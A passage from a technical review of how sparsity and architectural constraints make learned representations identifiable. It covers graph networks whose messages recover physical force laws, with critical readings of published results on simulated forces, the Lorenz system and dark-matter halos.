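*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) considers many prediction tasks that share one representation. Each task applies its own weights to the true latent variables, and most of those weights are zero. As with messages, mixing the variables leaves every prediction unchanged if the weights change to match. But a task that uses only z₁ needs one nonzero weight on the true variables and two on the rotated pair (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

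A single task isn't enough to identify the true variables, because a task that uses z₁ + z₂ needs two weights on the true variables but only one on the rotated pair. The theorem therefore assumes infinitely many tasks with varied weights. Among tasks that use the same variables, the weights must vary so freely that no fixed mixture of variables suits more than a vanishing share of the tasks, which rules out a finite list of weight vectors. Under these assumptions, any representation that allows perfect prediction on all tasks, with no more nonzero weights than the tasks have on the true variables, equals the true variables up to order and scale. The latent variables may depend on one another, and they don't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the observation.

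In a simulation, Lachapelle and colleagues fitted linear predictors with either an L1 or a squared penalty to separated and mixed versions of the same representation. When only 5% of the variables mattered and there were very few examples, the L1 penalty with separated variables predicted new data best. With many examples, all four combinations performed alike.

*Sparsity regularization via tree-structured environments for disentangled representations* (Layne, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) requires sparsity only in how tasks differ. The motivating example is predicting a trait from gene activity in related cell types. The cell types form a family tree, and only a few weights change between a parent and its child. The theorem assumes that each step in the tree changes at most one weight and that every latent variable's weight changes somewhere. A representation that mixes the latent variables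 would turn a change in one weight into changes in several, so the representation with the fewest changes is the true one up to order and scale.

Layne and colleagues simulated a tree with 128 leaves, five latent variables and 3,000 examples at each node below the root. They scored the result by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches each learned component with one true variable and averages the absolute correlations, so it is 1 if every variable has its own component. With one change per step, the MCC was 0.98. With no changes, every mixture has the same count, and the MCC fell to 0.52, compared with 0.44 for a network trained without the penalty. The MCC declined gradually as they allowed more changes per step, but stayed above that of the unpenalized network. Comparing one change with none isolates the effect of the changes well, because the tree, the latent variables and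 the penalty were the same in both cases.

### Sparse dependence of observations on latents

Both approaches need an order in time, known actions or labelled tasks in addition to the observations. DSReg, the method of Zheng and colleagues, needs only the observations, such as the pixels of an image, once another method has recovered the latent variables up to a rotation. The footprint of a latent variable is the set of observed quantities that change when the variable changes. DSReg searches for the rotation that gives the smallest total footprint.

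The main assumption, Structural Diversity, is that no two latent variables have the same footprint. Footprints may overlap, and one may contain another. For example, the lighting of a scene affects every pixel, while the colour of a ball affects only some. Earlier theorems of this kind excluded nested footprints.

Suppose z₁ affects only the first of two observed quantities and z₂ affects both:

x₁ = z₁ + sin z₂, x₂ = z₂ + sin z₂.

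The footprints have sizes 1 and 2, for a total of 3. After a 45-degree rotation, both components affect both quantities, so the total is 4. A mixture's footprint is the union of the footprints of the variables in it. The proof assigns each mixture a different one of the variables it contains, which is possible because a rotation is invertible. Replacing each mixture with its assigned variable cannot enlarge any footprint. For the total to stay the same, each mixture's footprint would have to equal that of its assigned variable. The mixture assigned to the variable with the smallest footprint also contains a second variable, whose footprint would have to fit inside the smallest one and so be either smaller or identical, and both are ruled out. So every rotation with the smallest total is a signed permutation, the last row of the ladder.

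If both variables had affected both quantities, the count would have been 4 before and after the rotation, so it could not have revealed the mixing.

The proof also assumes that the effects of different latent variables on one observed quantity cannot cancel. Exactly linear observations violate this assumption. If x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₂, the total is again 3. After rotation, x₁ depends only on the component (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and x₂ depends on both components, so the total is still 3. In simulations that blended linear and nonlinear observations, a nonlinear share of about 10% was enough to raise the MCC to 0.9.

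In practice, Zheng and colleagues first rescale the representation so that its components are uncorrelated with variance 1. Around each of many sample points, they fit a linear regression from the representation to the observations, which estimates the Jacobian there. They then search for the rotation that minimizes the average sum of the absolute entries of these Jacobians, again using an L1 penalty in place of a count. This penalty adds up the sizes of the components' effects on individual observed quantities, which a rotation changes even if the latent variables are Gaussian. An L1 penalty on messages instead adds up the sizes of the components themselves, whose distribution may be the same after any rotation.

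Rotating a representation cannot change how well a linear fit from all its components predicts the true variables. On three image benchmarks, this R² stayed the same while the MCC rose sharply:

| Benchmark | Latent variables | R² of the linear fit | MCC before | MCC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured regions | 8 | 0.918 | 0.625 | 0.958 |
| Moving objects | 8 | 0.924 | 0.591 | 0.961 |
| 3DShapes | 6 | 0.861 | 0.640 | 0.921 |

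With so few variables, even a random mixture reaches the MCC values seen before rotation. In a separate test with exactly Gaussian latent variables, a random rotation had an MCC of 0.64. Three standard methods that choose a rotation from the representation alone (principal component analysis, Varimax and FastICA) scored between 0.62 and 0.64, and DSReg scored 0.90. DSReg fell short of 1 because it used L1 as a substitute for a true count. In some of the simulated worlds, L1 was lowest at a slightly mixed rotation, even though a true count would have identified the variables.

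The 3DShapes images came from an existing data set, so the researchers had not designed the footprints. In one comparison on these images, DSReg reached an MCC of 0.92, against 0.76 for an older sparsity criterion applied to the same Jacobians. Variational autoencoders reached only about 0.27, but their penalty weight was untuned. In the same comparison on dSprites, another existing data set, DSReg reached 0.60 and the older criterion 0.57. The initial representation there linearly captured only about half of the variance of the latent variables, and no rotation can make up for what the encoder failed to capture linearly.

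Separating the variables helped when a later module could use only a few components. On the two benchmarks with eight latent variables, Zheng and colleagues tried to predict each variable from a single component, using a few labelled examples. The rotation raised R² from slightly below zero, which is worse than always guessing the average, to close to 0.9. With 2,048 latent variables, the method reached an MCC of 0.82, while an unrotated mixture would score about 0.09. The regressions need more neighbouring examples than latent variables, which limits how many variables the method can handle. All of these tests used simulated or rendered data.

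### Which axes a force would get

The same count applies to messages if the observed quantities are accelerations. Each component of acceleration, horizontal or vertical, depends only on the same component of the net force. Forces along these axes therefore have a total footprint of 2, and almost any rotation raises it to 4. Minimizing the footprint would select the axes in which the simulation records accelerations, even if that frame were turned by 30 degrees. For forces, the chosen axes thus reflect a convention about the output, whereas in a scene with a cup and a knife they separate objects.

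In a graph network, a researcher can also remove the rotation more directly, by using the derivative of the trained node function. For messages of the right width, the summation argument gives a node function of the form A(v)p + constant, where p is the pooled message and v is the receiver's state. Its derivative with respect to p is A(v), which a researcher can calculate from the trained network without knowing the true force. Multiplying a message by A(v) expresses it in the output's frame, as a contribution to the acceleration, up to a constant offset. This removes any linear map, including a rotation that varies with the receiver's speed, which a single fixed rotation cannot undo. The method requires the trained node function to be close to linear in p, which a researcher can check by calculating the derivative at several values of p for the same receiver.

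## Simulations in which the true law is known

When researchers write the force law into a simulation, they can compare every message with the force it might represent. Cranmer and colleagues did this in 2020 for six laws and four kinds of network, and Tan and colleagues repeated part of the work in 2026. The repetition is not independent, because Miles Cranmer is an author of both papers and Tan and colleagues generated their data with the earlier paper's code. It does show which results held up when networks were trained again.

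### Six laws and four networks

| System | Force between two bodies at distance r |
|---|---|
| 1/r | attraction of strength m₁m₂/r |
| 1/r² | attraction of strength m₁m₂/r² |
| Charges | strength 1/r², repulsive for like charges and attractive for unlike ones |
| Springs | strength 2(r − 1), pulling beyond a distance of 1 and pushing below it |
| Damped springs | the same, plus a drag proportional to speed |
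| Discontinuous | attraction of strength r² beyond a distance of 2, nothing closer in |

Cranmer and colleagues simulated each system in two and three dimensions, with four and with eight bodies. They drew the initial positions and velocities from a standard Gaussian and ran each simulation for 1,000 steps. To keep the force finite when two bodies nearly collide, they added 0.01 to every distance. They trained the standard, bottleneck, L1 and KL networks on these data with the same batch size, schedule and number of epochs, then measured the errors on new simulations from a different random seed.

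The published tables have one row for each law and dimension but don't give the number of bodies. The plotted fits for springs come from eight bodies, and a video of the training comes from four. The main text gives the discontinuous force as r², but the appendix lists a potential whose force would be 2(r − 1). The formula extracted from the network grows as r², so the main text is probably right.

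### Prediction errors in 2020

These are the average absolute errors in acceleration for nine of the twelve systems:

| System | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, 2D | 49 | 50 | 52 | 60 |
| Charges, 3D | 1.2 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 4.2 |
| 1/r, 2D | 0.077 | 0.069 | 0.079 | 3.5 |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.055 | 3.5 |
| 1/r², 2D | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 9.3 |
| 1/r², 3D | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 9.8 |
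| Springs, 2D | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.045 | 1.7 |
| Springs, 3D | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.090 | 3.8 |
| Discontinuous, 2D | 0.064 | 0.074 | 0.044 | 1.8 |

The L1 network had the lowest error in eight of the twelve systems and tied for the lowest in one other. Its margin was substantial for some systems, such as the one with the discontinuous force, but as small as 0.045 against 0.046 elsewhere.

In a published NeurIPS review of the 2020 paper, a reviewer asked whether the bottleneck did worse than the wider networks simply because it is a much smaller model. By the published architecture, it isn't much smaller. Narrowing the messages from 100 components to 2 removes weights only from the last layer of the message function and the first layer of the node function, which leaves about 188,000 of 247,000 parameters in two dimensions. Size also can't be the main reason for L1's lead, because the standard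 network is exactly as large as the L1 network and had a higher error than it in eight of the twelve systems. The bottleneck did better than the standard network in six systems, worse in four and equally well in two. L1's lead therefore seems to come more from a benefit of the penalty, which may simply reduce overfitting, than from a handicap of narrow messages.

Another reviewer objected to the original explanation, that narrow messages make optimization harder, asking "Why? Lottery ticket hypothesis?" The published paper offers only the lottery ticket hypothesis, without an argument or experiment to support it.

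The KL network had the highest error in every system. Its errors also varied less than the L1 network's. Leaving out charges in two dimensions, they ranged from 1.5 to 9.8, a factor of about 6, while those of the L1 network ranged from 0.044 to 3.4, a factor of 77. This is consistent with the earlier calculation that a KL weight of 1 allows an error of about 1 however strong the forces are, and it suggests that the weight was too high for most of these systems.

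### Linear fits and recovered formulas in 2020

For four of the six laws, Cranmer and colleagues also published the R² of a linear fit from the true force to the leading message components, and whether symbolic regression recovered the law from the most significant component. A reviewer had asked for a table of successes and failures, and for a measure such as R² in place of squared errors. A tick marks a recovered law:

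| System | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, 2D | 0.016 ✗ | 0.947 ✓ | 0.004 ✗ | 0.185 ✗ |
| Charges, 3D | 0.013 ✗ | 0.980 ✓ | 0.002 ✗ | 0.425 ✗ |
| 1/r, 2D | 0.000 ✗ | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.796 ✓ |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.000 ✗ | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.332 ✓ |
| 1/r², 2D | 0.004 ✗ | 0.993 ✓ | 0.990 ✓ | 0.770 ✗ |
| 1/r², 3D | 0.002 ✗ | 0.994 ✓ | 0.977 ✓ | 0.214 ✗ |
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 ✗ | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.883 ✓ |
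| Springs, 3D | 0.036 ✗ | 0.995 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.214 ✓ |

The study's main result is that the standard and bottleneck networks, shown in the first two columns, predict about equally well, but only the bottleneck's messages resemble forces. This agrees with the proof from summation, which covers messages of the right width but not wider ones. Under the 1/r² law, a few close encounters account for most of the variance, so messages can have an R² of 0.99 and still fit the weak forces between distant bodies poorly.

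The standard network's messages are not random, however. For 1/r in three dimensions, the regression returned

(0.041 + m₂ · [0.021 if Δz > 0, otherwise 0.067]) / r.

This formula has the sender's mass and the correct dependence on distance, but it depends on direction only through the sign of one separation. The message is always positive, so it can't be a component of a force. It looks more like part of a description of the sender, with other components presumably supplying the rest. That would be the "cheating" that wide messages allow, although one formula is not enough to establish it.

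In the paper's table, the bottleneck network's correlations are higher than the L1 network's in four systems and equal in three. L1's is higher only for springs in three dimensions, by 0.005, so the text of the paper is wrong to say that L1 showed the highest correlations. The text also describes the messages of all three constrained networks as highly correlated with the true forces, which is wrong for L1 on charges and for most of the KL column.

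### The L1 network on charges

The gap between prediction accuracy and message legibility is clearest in the charge simulations. In three dimensions, the L1 network had the lowest prediction error of the four networks, but a linear fit between its messages and the true force components had an R² of 0.002. Cranmer and colleagues do not explain this.

One possibility is that more components stayed active than the force has, so the ones with the highest variance need not have contained it. Another is that the messages were physically sensible but were not forces. Suppose the message is

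q₂ · (Δx, Δy) / r³,

which is the electric field that the sender produces at the receiver's position, up to sign. The node function knows the receiver's charge q₁ and can multiply by it after the sum. The prediction would be perfect. But q₁ is +1 for some receivers and −1 for others, so the force points along the field in one case and against it in the other, and over all pairs the correlation between the message and the force is zero. It is the same freedom that lets a gravitational message leave out the receiver's mass, with a far worse effect on the fit, because a varying mass only changes the strength of the force while a varying sign reverses it.

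Fitting receivers with positive and negative charge separately would test this idea, since both fits should be nearly perfect if it is right. Symbolic regression failed on the same networks, which counts against the idea, because an electric field has a short formula and the regression could have found it with q₂ among its variables.

### How much a recovered formula shows

In the KL column of the R² table, the scores don't correspond well to the ticks, which mark the laws that symbolic regression recovered. It recovered the spring law in three dimensions, where R² was 0.214, but missed the 1/r² law in two dimensions, where R² was 0.770. This may be partly because the regression used only the leading component. If the table averages R² over components, a three-dimensional network with one component that matches the force and two that don't would score about 0.33, which is the value listed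 for 1/r.

The paper also contradicts itself about springs in three dimensions under the KL penalty. The appendix lists this network among its failures, with the formula

0.57Δy + 0.32Δz,

while the table a little further on counts it as a success. The true law multiplies such a sum by (1 − 1/r), so the failed formula describes a spring with a natural length of zero. Cranmer and colleagues obtained the quoted formulas with *eureqa* and the table with PySR, because PySR allowed them to give every law the same number of search steps. They report that the two programs gave equivalent results when they had enough time. The disagreement therefore probably reflects how long each search ran, and a cross in the table may mean only that the search stopped too early.

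A tick can mean less than it seems to as well. For 1/r² in two dimensions, the paper lists the best formula at each level of complexity for a bottleneck message. Three of them are:

| Formula for the message | Complexity | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0148 | 1 | 1,570 |
| −142m₂Δy / r³ | 12 | 160 |
| (6.07 + 19.9m₂Δx − 154m₂Δy) / r³ | 20 | 18.4 |

The selection rule scores each formula against the next simpler one in the full list. The second formula scores 0.435 and the third 0.416, so the rule ranks the second slightly higher, even though it leaves out the horizontal separation. The second formula has the correct form, but its error is nearly nine times that of the third. Recovering the linear map, and not just the form of the law, requires the more complex third formula.

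One reviewer noticed something similar in the 1/r² formula for three dimensions, which lacks the Δz term that the expected formula contains. A single component can validly omit one direction if another component includes it, but the study fitted only one component per network, so the fits can't show whether another did.

### An energy in place of a force

Cranmer and colleagues trained a fifth network on the same data to learn energies. It computes one number for each pair of bodies and one for each body alone, adds them to get the total energy, and calculates the motion from the derivatives of that total. Energies add as forces do, so the same reasoning applies. Because an energy is a single number, the messages are designed to have exactly one component.

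This network had the lowest error of the five networks in five of the twelve systems. For springs in three dimensions, its error was 0.010, against 0.090 for L1. For charges in three dimensions, it was 3.5, against 0.94, so the paper's description of the two networks as comparable is true only as a rough average. The low errors are further evidence that a very narrow message need not reduce accuracy when the quantity it carries is additive.

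For charges, the formula for the pair energy was

0.0019q₁q₂/r − 0.0112 − 0.00143q₁ − 0.00112q₁q₂.

Only the first term depends on distance, so only that term affects the motion, and it has the correct form. Its small factor is harder to interpret, because the simulated potential is q₁q₂/r and this network has no node function that could enlarge a small energy afterwards. Cranmer and colleagues treat the factor as arbitrary, but unless it comes from the units of the data given to the network, the formula predicts forces that are far too weak.

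### The repetition of 2026

Tan and colleagues trained all four kinds of network again, and the pruned network, on simulations of four bodies in two dimensions. They used four of the laws and gave each function three hidden layers instead of two. They trained each network on 70% of a million snapshots for about 1.1 million optimization steps. They then ran symbolic regression on two message components per network, which took about ten minutes on a laptop processor.

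Each cell below gives the average absolute error and, in brackets, how many of the two formulas had the correct form:

| System | Standard deviation of accelerations | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges | 238 | 18.2 (0) | 19.1 (2) | 18.1 (1) | 39.8 (0) | 19.4 (2) |
| 1/r | 9.4 | 0.26 (1) | 0.25 (2) | 0.32 (2) | 15.4 (0) | 0.28 (2) |
| 1/r² | 314 | 24.1 (1) | 25.3 (2) | 21.7 (1) | 57.8 (2) | 23.8 (2) |
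| Springs | 7.5 | 0.24 (2) | 0.16 (2) | 0.20 (2) | 7.3 (2) | 0.23 (2) |

The absolute errors are about fifteen times as large as those from 2020 for 1/r², and less than half as large for charges. Rare close encounters probably account for much of this difference, so only comparisons within one study are useful.

The bottleneck result is the most stable within each study, and symbolic regression succeeded on every bottleneck network in both. The L1 network had a lower error than the bottleneck on charges and 1/r², but a higher error on 1/r and springs. For charges and for 1/r², one of the L1 network's two formulas failed. Symbolic regression had recovered the 1/r² law from the L1 networks in 2020.

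Pruning also succeeded on all eight components. Its errors were within about 12% of the bottleneck's for three laws and 44% higher for springs. According to SymTorch's *API Reference*, the user has to set the final width, so the experiment supports only the claim that a network pruned to the right width does about as well as one that has that width from the start.

Four of the standard network's eight formulas had the correct form, compared with none in 2020, although both spring formulas contained only the vertical separation. Longer training or the extra layer may have helped. The force can therefore sometimes be recovered from an unconstrained network, and only the 2020 data support a sharp distinction between constrained and unconstrained messages.

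The KL network again had the largest errors by far. For 1/r, its error of 15.4 is higher than the standard deviation of the accelerations. If the published figure is an average over the two components, always guessing the mean would have done better. But two KL networks, those for 1/r² and springs, yielded the correct law in both components. A network can therefore predict badly and still have messages with the right form. Perhaps the errors come from the node function, which has to extract two useful components from among 98 others.

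Tan and colleagues are generous in what they count as a correct form. One formula from an L1 network, for the 1/r² law, is

m₂ (Δx + Δy + 0.435) / r³.

The added 0.435 matters at short range. At a distance of 1, senders directly above and directly below the receiver should produce messages of equal size and opposite sign, but in this formula one message is 2.5 times as large as the other.

The paper's main text calls the 1/r and 1/r² forces repulsive, but in the 2020 code that generated the data, masses attract one another. Inspecting the messages doesn't resolve this discrepancy, because a linear map may reverse all their signs, and the node function then reverses them back.

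### Seeds and rotations

The tables in both studies give one value per network, with no spread over repeated training runs, so small differences such as 0.045 against 0.047 are hard to interpret. Random seeds strongly affected the results when Locatello and colleagues compared autoencoders, and they seem to have affected the KL networks here too. In 2020, symbolic regression recovered 1/r from the KL networks but failed on 1/r², and in 2026 the reverse happened. Neither result is good evidence that the KL penalty suits one law better than the other. The bottleneck succeeded in all sixteen attempts (eight networks in 2020 and eight components in 2026), which is much less likely to be luck.

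Neither study tested whether the linear map from force to message is a rotation, although one reviewer summarized the 2020 result as recovery of the forces "up to a rotation". The printed formulas allow a partial test. Every row of a rotation matrix has length 1, so if the map is a rotation, the vector of coefficients in a message formula, divided by the strength of the simulated law, should have length 1. For the gravity-like laws, the messages have to be compared with the force divided by the receiver's mass, because the formulas lack that mass.

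| Network | Law | Coefficients of the separations | Length after dividing by the law's strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, 2020 | 1/r², 3D | 0.021, −0.077 | 0.08 |
| Bottleneck, 2020 | 1/r², 2D | 19.9, −154 | 155 |
| L1, 2020 | Discontinuous, 2D | 0.19, 0.15 | 0.24 |
| L1, 2020 | Springs, 2D | 0.60, 1.36 | 0.74 |
| L1, 2026 | 1/r², 2D | 1, 1 | 1.41 |
| Bottleneck, 2026 | Springs, 2D | 1.86, 0.89 | 1.03 |

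Only the last value is close to 1, so most of these maps are not rotations. The values for the two bottleneck networks at the top differ by a factor of almost 2,000, as expected when nothing in the loss fixes the size of the messages. The maps could still be rotations multiplied by a constant, which would be nearly as useful to a reader. Checking this requires the coefficients of two components from the same network. Neither paper includes such a pair for a network that mixes the directions, but anyone could check in minutes by running the published code.

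In some of the 2026 networks, the messages seem to have matched the true force up to scale and a signed permutation, which is closer than a general rotation. In the KL networks for 1/r² and springs, and in the bottleneck network for charges, one message component contained only the horizontal separation and the other only the vertical one. The analysis of penalties gave no reason to expect this, because the KL penalty is the same for every rotation when the force has equal variance in all directions. Symbolic regression may have dropped small terms to keep the formulas short. The loss may also have helped, since it adds the absolute errors along the horizontal and vertical axes and so depends slightly on direction. A random rotation falls within 5 degrees of the axes about one time in nine, so three cases among twenty networks could also be chance.

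### The Lorenz system behind ten observations

Summation is not the only way to pin down a representation. Tan and colleagues applied the same method to the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, in which three quantities change according to

dz₁/dt = 10(z₂ − z₁), dz₂/dt = z₁(28 − z₃) − z₂, dz₃/dt = z₁z₂ − 2.7z₃.

Over time, the point (z₁, z₂, z₃) traces a shape with two lobes, called the attractor. Tan and colleagues simulated one trajectory of 160,000 steps, multiplied each state by a fixed random matrix to get ten observed numbers, and used half of the trajectory for training. Their network compresses the ten observations to three numbers with a linear encoder. A small nonlinear network then predicts the rates of change of these three numbers, and a linear decoder, computed as the pseudoinverse of the encoder, converts these rates into rates of change for the ten observations.

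After training, the three numbers traced the Lorenz attractor up to a linear map. This part of the result follows from the design, because the ten observations always lie in a three-dimensional subspace and the decoder can only produce vectors in the subspace that the encoder reads. To predict well, the encoder's subspace must match that of the observations, and the three encoded numbers are then an invertible linear function of the true state, plus an offset. Principal component analysis would have found the same subspace without learning any dynamics. The representation is compact because it has only three numbers, a width that Tan and colleagues chose to match the system. The loss also includes what they call a sparsity penalty, but it penalizes squares, which shrinks numbers without setting them to zero.

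The more informative part is what happened to the equations. Symbolic regression on the nonlinear network gave, for the first of the three encoded numbers,

(11.59 − 0.14x₂)(x₂ − x₀) + (0.82x₁ + 4.16)(0.50x₂ + 0.61x₀ + x₁ + 7.09) − 34.48,

where x₀, x₁ and x₂ are the encoded numbers. Nobody would recognise the Lorenz system in this. The original equations have seven terms in total, two of them products. After a general linear change of coordinates, each of the three equations can contain all ten possible terms up to second degree. With a force, a linear map leaves the law readable, because every component is still a weighted sum of separations multiplied by the same function of distance. Here the simplicity of the law depends on the coordinates, so linear identifiability is worth much less.

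A change of coordinates doesn't explain all of the difference. A linear change of variables keeps quadratic equations quadratic, but the other two formulas contain cubic terms, such as −0.01x₁x₂². These terms must be errors of either the network or the regression, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the network only approximates the true dynamics.

Getting readable equations would require searching for the linear map that makes them shortest, much as DSReg searches for the rotation with the smallest footprint. An older method, the SINDy autoencoder, comes closer to this by describing the encoded dynamics as a sparse combination of terms from a fixed list, which favours coordinates that need few terms. Tan and colleagues don't need to supply a list, but their loss does not favour coordinates in which the law is short.

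The formulas were still useful for prediction. On held-out data from the training trajectory, the network had a squared error of 8.2 and the formulas 15.7, both tiny compared with a variance of about 8,600. Retraining the encoder around the fixed formulas reduced their error on that trajectory to 12.7. On 200 new trajectories with random starting points, the formulas did substantially better than the network. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted to its single trajectory. The comparison somewhat favoured the formulas, because the search could use only addition, subtraction and multiplication, the operations that make up the Lorenz equations.

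### Transformers that predict orbits without Newton's law

Accurate predictions don't guarantee the true force law in transformers either. Tan and colleagues contrast the graph networks with a 2025 study by Vafa, Chang and colleagues, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, which trained transformers on the motion of planets. According to Tan and colleagues, the transformers predicted the orbits well, but symbolic regression on their predictions gave different force laws for different samples of the data instead of Newton's law of gravitation.

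Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture. They argue that a network without a suitable structure may learn one function in fragments spread over many components. A graph network applies the same function to each pair of bodies and must add the outputs, whereas a transformer has no part reserved for the effect of one body on another.

However, the two experiments differ in more than architecture. The graph networks learned from accelerations, which are forces divided by the receiver's mass. A planet's path can be predicted without computing any force, for instance by fitting an ellipse to its earlier positions. The regression also described a message inside the network in the graph-network experiment, but the network's predictions in the other.

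The standard graph network of 2020 is a cleaner comparison because it had the same architecture, data and training target as the bottleneck network. For 1/r in two dimensions, the standard network's error was 0.077 and the bottleneck network's was 0.069. A linear fit to the force gave an R² of 1.000 for the bottleneck network's messages and 0.000 for the two most variable components of the standard network's messages. Both networks summed over pairs, so the sum alone was not enough to make those components linear in the force.

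## Cases where the law is unknown or the data are measured

When nobody knows the true message, researchers cannot compute the R² of a linear fit to it and have to rely on indirect evidence: how few components stay active, how well an extracted formula predicts, and whether it still predicts outside the range of the training data. Such evidence can mislead. In the simulations of charges in three dimensions, the L1 network predicted best, although its leading messages did not fit the force.

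### One active component for dark matter

Dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the Universe. It collects in clumps called halos, whose gravity pulls in the ordinary matter that forms stars. Cranmer and colleagues took the final state of one simulated universe, with 215,854 halos, and trained a graph network to predict the overdensity at each halo,

δ = (ρ − ρ̄) / ρ̄,

where ρ is the smoothed density of matter at the halo's centre and ρ̄ is the average density. An overdensity of 1 means twice the average density. The network received the position, velocity and mass of each halo, and halos exchanged messages if they were less than 50 distance units apart. (One unit is about 3 million light years.) This gave 30,437,218 directed pairs, or an average of 141 incoming messages per halo, although the paper states an average of 71 neighbours.

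The messages had 100 components and the same L1 penalty as in the force experiments. After training, one component had a standard deviation of about 10⁻², while the other 99 were all below 10⁻⁸, so any cutoff between these values gives one active component. This number was not set in advance, as it would have to be with a bottleneck or a pruning schedule.

The definition of overdensity makes this result less surprising. Overdensity compares the total mass in a region with an average, and each object contributes one number to that total, which suggests a message with one component. The network still had to learn how much weight to give each neighbour, because halos contain only part of the matter and their masses predict the rest imperfectly.

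### What the extracted formula computes

Cranmer and colleagues ran symbolic regression on the active component and on the node function, combined the two results, and refitted the constants to the simulation data. For halo i, with mass Mᵢ and distance rᵢⱼ to neighbour j, the estimated overdensity is

−0.156 + eᵢ / (3.80 + 0.0809Mᵢ), with

eᵢ = Σⱼ (0.438 + Mⱼ) / (7.06 + (15.5rᵢⱼ)^20.3).

The formula adds a constant to each neighbour's mass and multiplies the result by a weight that depends on distance. It then sums these contributions, divides the total by a number that grows with the halo's own mass, and subtracts a constant.

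The hand-designed formula used for comparison adds up the masses of all neighbours within 20 units and multiplies the total by a number that depends on the halo's own mass. A third formula came from a network that received only positions and velocities, without masses.

| Estimate of the overdensity | Fitted constants | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| The same value for every halo | 1 | 0.421 |
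| Hand-designed, from masses | 3 | 0.121 |
| Extracted, from velocities | 7 | 0.120 |
| Extracted, from masses | 7 | 0.0882 |

The extracted formula with masses has a 27% lower error than the hand-designed one. The velocity formula is as accurate as the hand-designed one without using masses. Cranmer and colleagues explain this by treating the relative speed of two halos as a stand-in for mass, since heavier halos accelerate the matter around them to higher speeds. They write that velocities are easier to observe, so the velocity formula could be useful in practice.

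According to the paper, a neighbour's influence declines with distance, and the fitted exponent of 20.3 makes this decline extremely abrupt. With the printed constants, the weight is half its central value at a distance of 0.071, 89% at nine-tenths of that distance, and 13% at eleven-tenths. The formula therefore does almost the same as the hand-designed one, which adds up what lies inside a sphere and leaves out the rest.

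The velocity formula has a different exponent (13.2) and different constants, but its weight also falls to half at 0.071. The distances in these fits must be in rescaled units, because 0.071 in the text's units would lie inside a single halo, so they can't be compared directly with the smoothing radius of 20. But if the researchers smoothed the density over a sphere with a sharp edge, an accurate formula would need the same kind of edge. The network may have recovered the smoothing window used to define its target, which would be a correct result but not a discovery about dark matter.

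The extracted formula still differs from the hand-designed one in two ways. Each neighbour inside the sphere adds 0.438 regardless of its mass, so the estimate depends on the number of neighbours as well as their masses. Because the number of neighbours varies, this constant is not an arbitrary offset. Also, for the same surroundings, a heavier halo has a higher estimate in the hand-designed formula but a lower one in the extracted formula. Cranmer and colleagues left the detailed interpretation to a future astrophysics study. It is unclear which difference lowers the error, but refitting the hand-designed formula with a free radius and a count of neighbours would help to separate their effects.

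For a given halo mass, the extracted formula is linear in the sum eᵢ, which is the form derived in the proof from summation. But that proof assumes perfect predictions, so it doesn't guarantee here that the component is each neighbour's true contribution. The velocity formula's estimate levels off as the sum grows, rather than changing linearly, so its individual messages can't be read as shares of the overdensity.

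### Dense halos withheld from training

To test generalisation, Cranmer and colleagues removed the 20% of halos with an overdensity above 1 and trained a new network on the rest. Symbolic regression gave a formula of the same form as before. They fitted its constants to the remaining halos only and compared the network with the formula on the removed halos.

| | Error on training halos | Error on withheld dense halos |
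|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network fits the training halos better than the formula does, but on dense halos its error more than doubles, while the formula's error rises by only a tenth. Refitting the formula changes its exponent only from 20.3 to 21.3 and leaves the distance at which the weight halves at about 0.071.

This is good evidence that the formula captures a pattern that holds beyond the training range. A sum of nearby masses keeps growing in crowded regions, and so should the overdensity. A network with hundreds of units per layer can fit the sparse regions closely and still be wrong in crowded ones. But the published test doesn't include the hand-designed formula, which is also a sum of masses and might have generalised just as well. Short additive formulas in general may therefore have the same advantage.

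The test also doesn't isolate the effect of compact messages. The L1 penalty made the formula easier to find, since symbolic regression had only one component to fit, but the network that generalised poorly had the same penalty. The training and withheld halos came from the same simulation, with one set of cosmological parameters, so the test can't show whether the fitted constants would hold in a universe with a different amount of matter.

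A single active component shows that, at this level of accuracy and with this penalty, one number per neighbour is enough to predict overdensity. A second, weaker component might have reduced the error, but by too little to offset its L1 penalty. The network's error on the training halos was 22% lower than the formula's, so the formula leaves out something the network used. The evidence supports calling the formula a good summary of one simulation, but not a law.

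### Two components and the density of the Universe

In a later application, *A universal equation to predict Ω_m from halo and galaxy catalogues*, Shao, de Santi and colleagues (2023) tested generalisation more broadly. They looked for a formula for Ω_m, the share of the Universe's energy density that is matter. They trained a graph network on halo catalogues from 1,000 simulations with Ω_m between 0.1 and 0.5. Each catalogue listed the positions and speeds of halos but not their masses, and the network connected halos less than about 1.35 megaparsecs apart (in cosmological units, which divide out the expansion rate).

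Shao and colleagues limited every message and every node's output to two components, because each component needs its own formula. The network's average error was about 6%, only slightly higher than the 5.6% of their earlier, wider network. The earlier network also pooled messages in three ways instead of one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width. After symbolic regression had replaced every part of the narrower network, the error was 6.7%.

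The individual components were arbitrary, because nothing in the training favours the mixture of components with the shortest formula. Symbolic regression gave a poor formula for the second output of the node function but a better one for the sum of the first and second outputs, so Shao and colleagues used the sum and subtracted the first output afterwards.

They also edited the message formulas by hand, replacing arbitrary combinations of the two halos' speeds with only the difference between them. This made the predictions more accurate. The final equations therefore reflect both what the network learned and a physical judgement about the form they should take.

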